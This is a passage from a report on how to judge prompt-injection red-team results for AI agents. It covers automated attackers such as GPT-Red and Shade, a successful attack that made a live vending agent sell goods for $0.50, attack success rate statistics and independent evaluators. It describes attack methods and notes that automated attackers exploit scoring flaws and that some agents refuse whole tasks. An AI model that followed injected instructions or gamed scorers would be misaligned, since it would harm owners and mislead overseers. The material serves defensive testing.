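These scenarios may have been easier to break than real ones. The attacker's goal was a random, mostly harmless action, such as logging a health reading while the user was booking a tutor, so a model trained to recognise harmful actions had less evidence of an attack. Kurakin and colleagues also switched off Google's defences outside the model. In a smaller test on AgentDojo with those defences on, a version of the program running on another model broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios, with about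 25 attempts at each. No people attacked these scenarios, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse than the program.

### What each kind of red team misses

Automated red teams mostly search within limits that somebody else has set. GPT-Red was told where to write and what to achieve. The *GPT-Red* paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. A person testing the office assistant might notice that the accounting system pays any invoice forwarded to a certain address, but a program told to attack the payment tool would have no reason to look there. The arena comparison did not test whether people can find such attacks, because the organisers also told them where to write and what to achieve.

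SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) reports that GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited at attacks in images, and that human testers will keep covering those gaps. The paper says only that GPT-Red has had less training on both, and on jailbreaks, and that OpenAI plans to extend it. OpenAI did train it to put attacks in images, and the paper shows a convincing fake receipt as an example. Less training is a good reason to expect weaker results, but the paper's main comparisons don't measure how much weaker.

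Automated attackers can also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring code counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly exploit such ambiguous cases. If nobody reads the successful attacks, a red team can report many scoring errors as failures of the defender.

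Apart from their cost, human teams leave different gaps in coverage. Volunteers choose attacks they expect to succeed, which may leave less promising parts of the grid untested. If nobody attacks the office assistant through calendar invitations, the reason may only be that email looked easier. An automated red team will work through every cell if the budget lasts.

### From the simulator to the live agent

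Automated red teams need many attempts, and few owners would allow thousands of attacks on a live agent that can pay invoices. The attempts therefore usually take place in a simulator, and the results may not hold for the real agent.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on Vendy, an agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, changes prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a close simulation of it, where it could try attacks and watch the agent's tool calls. It then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. Vendy cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered a new item worth more than $100 and offered it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way in July 2026.

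This single case shows that practising on a close simulation can be enough to break a real agent, but not how often attacks work on the real agent when the simulation is less exact.

A simulator can make an agent look more or less vulnerable than it is. If the office assistant's simulated payment tool accepts any account number, the red team will report a theft that the real payment software would have refused. If the simulator gives the assistant access to three folders, while the employee's real account opens three hundred, the red team may wrongly report that little can leak. The live agent might also have a newer model, a filter that the simulator lacks, or memories from earlier tasks.

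The arena's results hint that attacks succeed less often in more realistic scenarios. In many of its tool scenarios, a language model made up the tools' responses, and 4.8% of attempts succeeded. In the coding scenarios, which drew on records of real coding agents, 2.5% succeeded. The organisers think realism may explain part of the difference, perhaps because developers train their models on similar records, but the tasks and goals also differed.

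The tester should therefore take some of the attacks that worked in the simulator and repeat them on the deployed configuration, with the real permissions and defences. Some attacks that nearly worked are also worth including, since the real agent may be weaker than the copy. The owner can limit the damage by using a dummy finance folder and a bank account that the company controls. Each attack needs several tries here too, since many of the arena's successful attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model.

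Developers can also use what happens to a live agent to build simulations. Reflection's Beam model runs a vending business in the company's New York cafeteria, where Andon Labs caps spending and a person approves bank transfers. Because those controls stop some actions, the team records what the agent attempts as well as what it achieves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Andon Labs plans to turn selected moments from the business into environments it can replay many times. An owner could do the same with any suspicious email the office assistant receives.

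### How teams combine people and programs

The usual division of labour between human and automated red teams predates the current automated attackers. In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI described how outside experts explored a model in areas OpenAI had chosen, and how OpenAI then turned their findings into repeatable automated tests. Automated attackers at the time could produce many examples, but they tended to repeat known strategies or invent new ones that didn't work.

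Developers now also use people's attacks to train automated attackers. Gray Swan built one, called Shade, partly from techniques that competitors had used in its arena. Reflection hired Gray Swan to run Shade against Beam, with up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual prompt injections seldom worked, but a persistent search could still succeed in most scenarios. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models, so it may have been less effective than an attacker trained against Beam.

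People also check what the programs find. When Reflection used its own automated attackers to look for harmful output, its safety team reviewed the apparent violations by hand. People can direct the search too, because GPT-Red responds well to a few examples or a general hint about which strategy to try. A tester who spots an odd weakness in the office assistant can describe it to the program and have it try variations on every path.

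For the office assistant, one or two people could first spend a few days exploring the real system, looking for forgotten permissions and consequences that nobody had listed. A program could then attack each cell of the grid in a simulator, using the same budget for each. The testers would read the attacks scored as successful, discard any scored wrongly, and spend their remaining time on near misses and on attacks that take several exchanges. They would confirm the serious findings on the deployed configuration, then add those attacks to the owner's fixed tests.

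Competitions are moving towards deployed agents too. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week contest, run by Gray Swan, in which people attack production agent software. Its results should provide better evidence about agents in use than the first arena could, because the first arena tested models with their filters switched off.

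## What does a low or zero attack success rate show?

Imagine a log of 100 attacks on the office assistant, ten in each of ten scenarios, with six successes. The success rate per attempt is 6%. ASR@10, the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts succeeds, could be as low as 10% or as high as 60%, depending on where the successes fell:

| Where the six successes fell | Success per attempt | ASR@3 | ASR@10 |
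|---|---|---|---|
| All in one scenario | 6% | 9.7% | 10% |
| One in each of six scenarios | 6% | 18% | 60% |

The ASR@3 column comes from the same log. If *c* of a scenario's *n* attempts succeeded, the chance that *k* attempts picked at random include a success is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* things from *n*. ASR@*k* is the average of this chance over all the scenarios. For *k* = 1 the formula gives *c*/*n*, so ASR@1 equals the success rate per attempt if every scenario had the same number of attempts. The formula treats attempts as interchangeable. If the attacker learned from earlier failures, the tester should instead count the scenarios that fell within the first *k* attempts.

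The rate per attempt better measures the risk from an attacker who sends one email to each of a thousand companies, while ASR@*k* better measures the risk from one who keeps working on a single company. The two can rank models differently, as they do in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a report on a model's safety tests) for Claude Fable 5.1. Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, made 200 attempts against both Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in each of 14 scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Both models used thinking, a setting in which they reason before acting. Five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and two against Fable 5.1, in two different scenarios. Opus 5 did worse per attempt (0.18% against 0.07%), but attacks on it succeeded in fewer scenarios. With so few successes, either difference could be chance.

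### Repeated attempts

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues quote the same figures but attribute them to Shade's coding test. Several newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but its figures are a good example of how risk grows with repeated attempts.

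If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success, independently of the others, then

ASR@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The table compares the published figures with this formula and with a second calculation, which assumes that attempts succeed about 7.5% of the time in 63% of scenarios and never in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Published | Independent, same chance everywhere | Independent, 37% of scenarios immune |
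|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Differences between scenarios are therefore enough to explain the gap. Extra attempts add nothing in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will, so ASR@*k* rises more slowly than the simple formula predicts. This holds for any mix of easy and hard scenarios, not only the one in the table.

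Dependence between attempts could produce the same gap. If an attacker's second email is a light rewording of the first, it will probably fail for the same reason. The three published averages don't show which explanation is right, but the two explanations predict different results from further testing. If 37% of scenarios are immune, a thousand attempts would do no better than a hundred. If the attacker only kept repeating itself, a new technique might break many of the remaining scenarios.

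Learning has the opposite effect. Opus 4.6 never lost in the first round of the contests run by Jain and colleagues, so the formula would have predicted no losses, but it lost some in later rounds.

### Newer models

Anthropic has retired the older benchmark that it used to report, because its models had nearly stopped failing it. It now reports results on one that Gray Swan built from attacks in its public competitions. The September version has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The last column applies the independence formula to the rounded rate for one attempt:

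| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The last column is approximate because the single-attempt rates are rounded. For Fable 5.1, the unrounded rate for one attempt could be between 0.05% and 0.15%, which would give 0.7% to 2.2% for fifteen attempts.

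These rates are low, but they come from a fixed set of attacks and change when the set does. Anthropic's July card for Opus 5 gave its ASR@15 as 2.0%, less than half the September figure. Between July and September, Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks. Anthropic also began to include fallback, in which its safety classifiers pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For the same reason, the difference between Opus 4.5's 4.7% and Fable 5.1's 0.1% doesn't measure progress between those models.

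Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later in September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the system card for Fable 5.1's successor.

### How much can a zero rule out?

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no successes can ask how large *p* could be before such a result became surprising, with "surprising" usually meaning a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

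upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives the rule of three used earlier for false alarms.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Upper bound on *p* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

So ten failed attacks are compatible with a true attack success rate of one in four. Even the 1% bound may be too high for an assistant that pays invoices, if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

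The bound also depends on the attempts being independent, and they seldom are. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten techniques, each reworded 30 times. If a technique either works in every wording or in none, the tester has really run ten trials. Survey statisticians handle this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of attempts per technique, and ρ measures how closely the results of attempts with the same technique agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always). For 300 attempts with 30 wordings of each technique, the approximate bounds are:

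| ρ | Effective attempts | Upper bound on *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 44 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14.3% |
| 1 | 10 | 25.9% |

Even modest agreement makes the result much weaker. The tester can't estimate ρ from a log with no successes, because every attempt had the same result. The tester could run the same attacks on a weaker agent and see whether the successes cluster by technique, although the clustering might differ on the stronger agent.

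Anthropic's September card reports a real zero of this kind. No attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a product that uses a web browser, with auto mode on, across 110 environments with ten attempts in each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would be below about 0.3%. Treating each environment as one trial is safer, and bounds ASR@10 instead. On that basis, an attack could still succeed within ten attempts in up to 2.7% of environments like these.

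### Attackers choose their attacks

Even when the attempts are independent, the bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. Suppose one in 200 of the texts that a tester's program can write would get the office assistant to share the finance folder. The chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%. The tester would then correctly report an upper bound of 1%. But a thief who finds one of the working texts can keep sending it, and may succeed nearly every time.

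The attacker might also use a kind of text that the tester's program never writes, and then the bound doesn't apply at all. Gray Swan trained a stronger version of Shade for longer, on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts in each, the September card gives these results for models using thinking, without the extra safeguards against prompt injection:

| Model | Earlier attacker: success per attempt | Scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: success per attempt | Scenarios broken |
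|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Sonnet 5's 0.3% attack success rate comes from 8,000 attempts, which is plenty of data. More attempts by the earlier attacker would have measured that attacker's success rate more precisely, but would not have shown what a better attacker could do.

The 90.93% rate also doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it used for the test, and Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the deployment and could be detected on each attempt. The browser test instead gave the defender an advantage, because its attacks came from earlier tests on Claude Opus 4.7 and nobody had revised them to get past Fable 5.1 with auto mode on.

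A zero attack success rate on one kind of task may not apply to another. VentureBeat, citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reports that no attack succeeded in a coding environment over 200 attempts. If those attempts were independent trials, that result would put the rate below about 1.5%. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt.

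### Scoring errors

A tester can score an attack by checking the system's state, such as the finance folder's access list, after each attempt. This check gives a definite answer but covers only what its designer thought of. If the assistant copied the folder's contents into a calendar invitation, the access list wouldn't change. A language model that processes the whole record might detect the copying, but it might also count a harmless action as a successful attack or rely on an agent's false account of what it did.

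Let *t* be the share of real successes that the scorer counts, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

recorded rate = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

When *p* is small, false positives can make up most of the recorded rate. If 0.5% of attacks truly succeed, and the scorer catches 90% of them (*t*) but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes (*f*), the recorded rate is about 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. When the recorded rate is zero, missed successes matter more. The upper bound then applies to *pt*, so the tester has to divide it by *t* to get a bound on *p*. If the scorer catches only half of real successes, 300 attempts with no recorded success support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

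Such errors are common enough to affect published results. According to *Gray Swan*, an online digest entry, Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading problems in the benchmark that Anthropic later retired. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026), the scoring rules raised an alarm whenever an agent's actions matched a suspicious pattern, and 70% to 90% of the alarms were false. The team counted an attack as verified only if the agent read an injection and immediately afterwards performed a dangerous operation that succeeded. That rule excludes coincidences but would miss an attack that took effect a few steps later.

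Failures need checking too. Suppose the tester reads the records of 300 unsuccessful attempts on the office assistant and sorts them:

| What happened | Attempts | Does it show resistance? |
|---|---|---|
| The task crashed before the assistant read the email | 40 | No |
| The assistant never opened the email | 80 | No, the model never met the attack |
| The assistant tried to share the folder but got its name wrong | 30 | No, the model obeyed |
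| The assistant refused the whole task, including the employee's request | 50 | Partly, at the cost of the work |
| The assistant did the employee's task and ignored the injection | 100 | Yes |

The attack success rate is zero, but only 180 of the attacks reached the model, and it followed 30 of them (17%). A more capable model might get the folder's name right, so an upgrade could turn those 30 failed attacks into leaks.

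Some published tests account for attacks that the model never reads. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic counted successes as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, which gave 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with its safeguards on. For the newer browser test, it chose environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Both approaches measure how often the model follows an injection it has read. To estimate the overall risk, an owner also needs to know how often the assistant would read one.

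Refusals can be hard to interpret when a provider's filter causes them. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, the classifiers sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded in 56.87% of attempts overall, always through that older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a success. If the classifiers had ended the session instead, the same test would probably have recorded an ASR of zero while the agent did much less of its work. The 2,826 requests also don't show that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the classifiers chose which ones it saw.

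Wrong settings can also distort an attack success rate. Gray Swan found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" for several Claude models had used thinking, because the default had changed. The success rate in computer use for Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in the July card and 3.57% in the corrected September card. The September test also included fallback, so the wrong setting may not explain the whole difference.

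Before relying on a zero, a tester can run the same attacks on the agent with its defences off, or on a model known to be weak. If nothing succeeds there either, the attacks may never have reached the model, or the scorer may be broken. The tester should also check that the scorer counts a few staged successes, such as a dummy folder that someone has deliberately shared.

### Luck in the search

An automated red team makes random choices, such as which earlier attack to revise next. A number called the random seed fixes those choices, so two runs with different seeds can try different attacks even when everything else is the same.

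Bhatt and colleagues measured the effect in 28 runs against an agent on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached and starts new searches from them. Two versions of the program differed in how they decided whether a situation was new. One compared only the tools the agent had used, while the other also compared the user's messages. The team ran each version with the same five seeds and counted alarms, most of which were probably false:

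| Version | Average alarms per seed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Tools and messages | 4.6 | 6.0 |

Individual runs produced between 0 and 16 alarms. The paper calls this an eightfold spread, but a range that starts at zero can't be expressed as a ratio, and 16 is about 3.5 times the average for the version that produced it. The message-reading version looks better on average, but the difference between the averages is only about as large as its standard error, and neither version was consistently better across seeds.

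The 16 alarms came from seed 42, which the team also used for several other experiments. In one of them, the alarms fell from 16 to 1 when the team added rewards for promising attacks, and the team concluded that such rewards do harm. But the starting count for seed 42 was unusually high, so some of the drop may only be a return to normal. Finding out would require a comparison over several seeds.

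An unlucky seed can also produce a zero success rate. When the team combined all three of its improvements, the program raised no alarms and the agent made no tool calls. The search had failed, so this result is not evidence that the agent was secure. Bhatt and colleagues found that their averages settled after three or four seeds, but they tried only one ordering of the seeds and don't offer this as a general rule. A tester can keep adding seeds until the conclusion stops changing, and should report every run, including those that found nothing.

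### What a report should state

To make a success rate interpretable, a report needs to give:

1. The model version, settings, tools, permissions and defences, and any fallback model that answered some of the requests.
2. What the attacker knew and could observe, whether it revised attacks after failures, and how many attempts it had in each scenario.
3. The number of scenarios, attempts and successes, and the number of scenarios broken, as counts as well as percentages.
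4. The techniques tried and the number of attempts with each, so that a reader can judge how many of the attempts were really independent.
5. The rule for success, who or what applied it, and how many errors turned up when people checked a sample of both successes and failures.
6. The number of attempts that crashed or never reached the model, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed.
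7. The number of separate runs and the result of each.

A supplier can provide much of this by releasing the log without the attack texts. Each line would describe one attempt, giving its scenario, technique, run, position in the sequence and outcome. A buyer who expects a thief to send fifty emails could then calculate ASR@50, even if the supplier had published only the single-attempt rate.

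## How can an outsider tell whether a claimed protection was tested?

Suppose a supplier tells the office assistant's owner that its product "stops 99.8% of prompt injections". Even without the test logs, the owner can ask how the supplier got that number. The questions below are in order, because a bad answer to an early one can make the rest irrelevant. For example, extensive attacks don't support the claim if the testers ran them on a different model.

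| Question | Answer that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Which configuration did the testers attack, and when? | Only a model's name, or a version that customers no longer use |
| Which defences were on? | Different ones from those in the product, or nobody recorded the settings |
| Who attacked, and what did they know? | Only the supplier's own staff, or outsiders who knew nothing about the defence |
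| Did they revise attacks that failed, and how many attempts did they have? | They replayed a list, or gave up after a few attempts |
| Which sources, actions and techniques did they try? | "Every OWASP category", with no list of paths |
| How did they decide whether an attack had succeeded? | They read the agent's replies but didn't check its files and accounts |
| How much legitimate work did the agent still complete? | No figure, or one from a run with the defences off |
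| What did they leave untested? | "Nothing" |

A supplier can answer all eight without revealing a single attack text, so secrecy is a poor reason for refusing.

Suppose this supplier does answer. In March, its engineers put 500 published attacks in emails and replayed them against the assistant with its detector on. They read the assistant's replies and counted one success. They didn't measure utility, and the product has since moved to a new model. The 99.8% matches their count, but it describes only how an old version handled well-known attacks from one source. Even for that version it may be too high, because engineers who read only the replies would miss a leak like the one from the finance folder.

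The most useful answer to the question about defences is a pair of attack success rates (ASRs) from the same attacks, one with the defence off and one with it on, because some models resist a fixed test without any defence.

Every test of an agent leaves gaps, so "nothing" is a bad answer to the last question. Whether a tester can list those gaps is a fairly good sign of whether they have mapped the agent's paths.

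### Five grades of evidence

The answers place a claim in one of five grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A description of the design | The defence could work, if the supplier built it as described |
| A static test | The agent resisted those particular attacks in that set-up |
| An adaptive test by the defence's maker | The defence held up against people who knew it well but hoped it would survive |
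| An independent adaptive test | The defence held up, on a test agent, against people with no stake in its survival |
| An independent test of the deployed configuration, with its coverage stated | The listed paths through this agent resisted an attacker of known strength, on that date |

Independent tests rank above makers' tests mainly because Nasr and colleagues broke defences whose makers had reported near-zero attack success rates. A test of the deployed configuration ranks higher still, because Chen and colleagues found that results vary widely between settings.

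The grades apply to claims that an agent is safe. To show that it is unsafe, one replayed attack is enough.

The grades also leave out how strong the attacker was. Narisetty and colleagues' test of Progent was independent and adaptive, but it used only one handwritten template. A maker that spends months and a large computing budget trying to break its own defence may produce better evidence, despite the conflict of interest. An owner therefore needs to know the attacker's budget and ability as well as the grade.

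A design description is worth more for a fixed rule than for a classifier, because the owner can quickly confirm that the rule works.

GPT-Red's attack on Andon Labs' live vending agent comes close to the top grade, but the test covered only three goals. This narrow coverage hardly matters because GPT-Red achieved all three, but if it had failed at all of them, Andon Labs would have learned little about whether the agent could resist attacks with other goals.

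A supplier usually can't provide evidence of the top grade because it doesn't know which folders the employee's account can access or who is on the payment list, so the owner has to commission that test.

### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

In its July 2026 post on *GPT-Red*, OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model yet against prompt injection. A buyer could easily read the three main figures as three measurements of the same thing:

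| Published figure | Attacks | What OpenAI counted |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on 0.05% | Direct injections by GPT-Red | Average success over all of GPT-Red's attempts, in environments held out from training |
| Below 10% | One class of direct injection, called "Fake Chain-of-Thought" | Success rate of that class, which had exceeded 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| Above 97% accuracy | Indirect injections in developer tools and browsing | Accuracy on several of OpenAI's own benchmarks |

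The office assistant's owner worries about email from strangers, so the most relevant figure is the one for indirect injections. If "accuracy" means the share of attacks that the model resisted, up to 3% of indirect injections succeeded. That is up to 60 times the 0.05% for direct injections in the first row.

The two figures for direct injections are also hard to combine. If the "Fake Chain-of-Thought" class still succeeds 5% of the time, it can make up at most 1% of GPT-Red's attempts, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.05%. Perhaps GPT-Red now seldom uses that class, or the class succeeds far less often than the 10% limit allows, or the two figures come from different sets of attacks. An attacker could ignore GPT-Red's mix of attacks and send only the class that works best.

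OpenAI also reports six times fewer failures on its hardest direct injection benchmark than with its best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News identifies as GPT-5.5. Without the underlying rates, a reader can't tell whether failures fell from 60% to 10% or from 0.6% to 0.1%.

The 0.05% is also limited by the choice of attacker. After it finished training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write injections, trained GPT-5.6 on them, and then measured GPT-5.6 Sol's robustness with attacks from GPT-Red. Training a model on attacks that beat it is much of the point of red-teaming, but a low score afterwards shows mainly that the model has learned to resist this attacker. Because the environments were held out, the score also shows that the resistance carries over to new settings, though not that it carries over to attackers that use different methods.

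OpenAI could test that by training GPT-Red further against the finished model, or by publishing results from an attacker whose work wasn't used in the training. The post reports that more training of this kind has turned up "new threats that can break existing models", which is a reason to expect some of these attacks to succeed.

The post reports that normal capabilities are unaffected and that OpenAI designed tasks to detect excessive refusals, but it gives no figures for either. It also doesn't state how many attempts GPT-Red had per scenario or whether OpenAI's other safeguards were on.

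The 0.05% comes from the maker's own adaptive test, which used GPT-Red, an unusually strong attacker that the defender had trained against. It is good evidence of progress, because GPT-Red could break nearly every earlier model, but it isn't the chance that an email will get the office assistant to pay a false invoice.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives a very different impression of the same model. PromptArmor, a security company, took office tasks from a public benchmark called GDPval and added attacks based on ones that its researchers had discovered in real products. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware. These are some of the results, with the company's 95% margins of error:

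| Model | ASR |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (±4.0) |

Both the 33.3% and OpenAI's 0.05% may be correct. PromptArmor added its attacks to long professional tasks, while OpenAI's figure is for direct injections from an attacker that the model had trained against. The comparison shows that the 0.05% is weak evidence about other attacks. FrontierBreach's tasks are also much closer to the office assistant's work.

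PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and advertises that its benchmark has the leading attack success rate on models from every provider, so it has a reason to keep test cases that break models and drop those that don't. If it did, the successes would still be real, but the rates would be a poor estimate of how often a typical malicious document works. OpenAI, by contrast, has an interest in low success rates. A result deserves a little more trust when it goes against the source's interest, such as when a security vendor finds that a model resisted nearly all of its attacks.

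PromptArmor's published margins of error may be too narrow. It labels its results "*k* = 5", and all of its percentages are consistent with 210 runs per model, so it probably ran 42 cases five times each. The published margins are close to what 210 independent runs would give. But if the five runs of each case always agreed, the margin for GPT-5.6 Sol would be about ±14 points. Even the published margins are too wide to show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 did better.

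FrontierBreach is independent, but its design suggests that every model faced the same prepared attacks, which would make it a static test. An attacker who revised the attacks for one model could then do better than the leaderboard indicates. The leaderboard also ranks models on ASR alone, so it doesn't show whether the models with low rates completed more of the legitimate work or less.

An owner could reasonably use FrontierBreach to help choose a model. It can't replace a test of the owner's own assistant, because PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort in its own set-up, without the owner's permissions, filters or payment rules.

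### What makes a tester independent?

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as one reason to use outside testers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls for testers who have expertise, hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and do not depend on it financially or operationally.

Companies find the financial condition hard to meet. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. EconoTimes'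 *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could help.

Even a tester who takes no money may be unable to see or publish important evidence. The table compares the terms on which three evaluators recently began or agreed to work inside AI developers: METR and Transluce, which are nonprofits, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

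| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
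| Limits on publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in categories set in advance | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may disclose about those limits | That redactions occurred, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which access requests OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions |

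The OpenAI terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Apollo statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

The last row matters most to an outside reader, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Because METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, readers know that they are relying on METR's judgement for much of the argument. Otherwise, the report would have seemed to be based on thin evidence.

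The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. That may help OpenAI's overseers hold the company to account, but it doesn't help a buyer, who sees only the public version.

Critics think OpenAI's terms for assessors are too restrictive. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who objects that the assessors have narrow scopes and can't read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

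Publication can also come late. The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a security flaw, because publishing a working attack before the fix would help thieves. But a buyer may end up reading about a model that the developer has already replaced, and the absence of bad news may only reflect the delay.

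### Inside the developer, but not inside the agent

A supplier might tell the office assistant's owner that independent evaluators have full access to the company that developed the assistant's model. That could be true even if nobody has ever attacked an assistant like this one.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the work of Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. The initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of these assessments addresses whether a stranger's calendar invitation can make an agent delete a customer's files.

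A supplier could truthfully advertise that METR had evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, and a buyer might wrongly assume that the evaluation covered prompt injection. The evaluation set out to measure the length of the software tasks the model could complete (METR, 2026). METR calls it an independent external evaluation, and carried it out under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve METR's post about it.

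Accenture's work at Anthropic comes closer, because it will include red-teaming models and testing their safeguards, but its target is still the developer's models. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. She added that testing a complete agent is still expensive.

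Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model isn't enough, because many risks depend as much on the developer's procedures and controls around the model as on the model itself. The same reasoning applies to a customer's setup, since someone working inside OpenAI can't see that the customer's accounting system pays any invoice forwarded to a certain address.

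OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes collaboration with the American and British government institutes on deploying AI securely. But when an office connects a product to its own folders and bank account, neither institute has seen that configuration.

An owner who hires a tester can copy the better terms of these contracts. The fee shouldn't depend on the result, and the tester shouldn't sell the defence under test or a competing one. The owner should receive the full report, even if the supplier may remove attack details from any public version. The contract should let the tester list in the report every request for access that the supplier or the owner refused. For example, if the supplier won't let anyone attack the payment tool, the report will show that path as untested.

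### When a result expires

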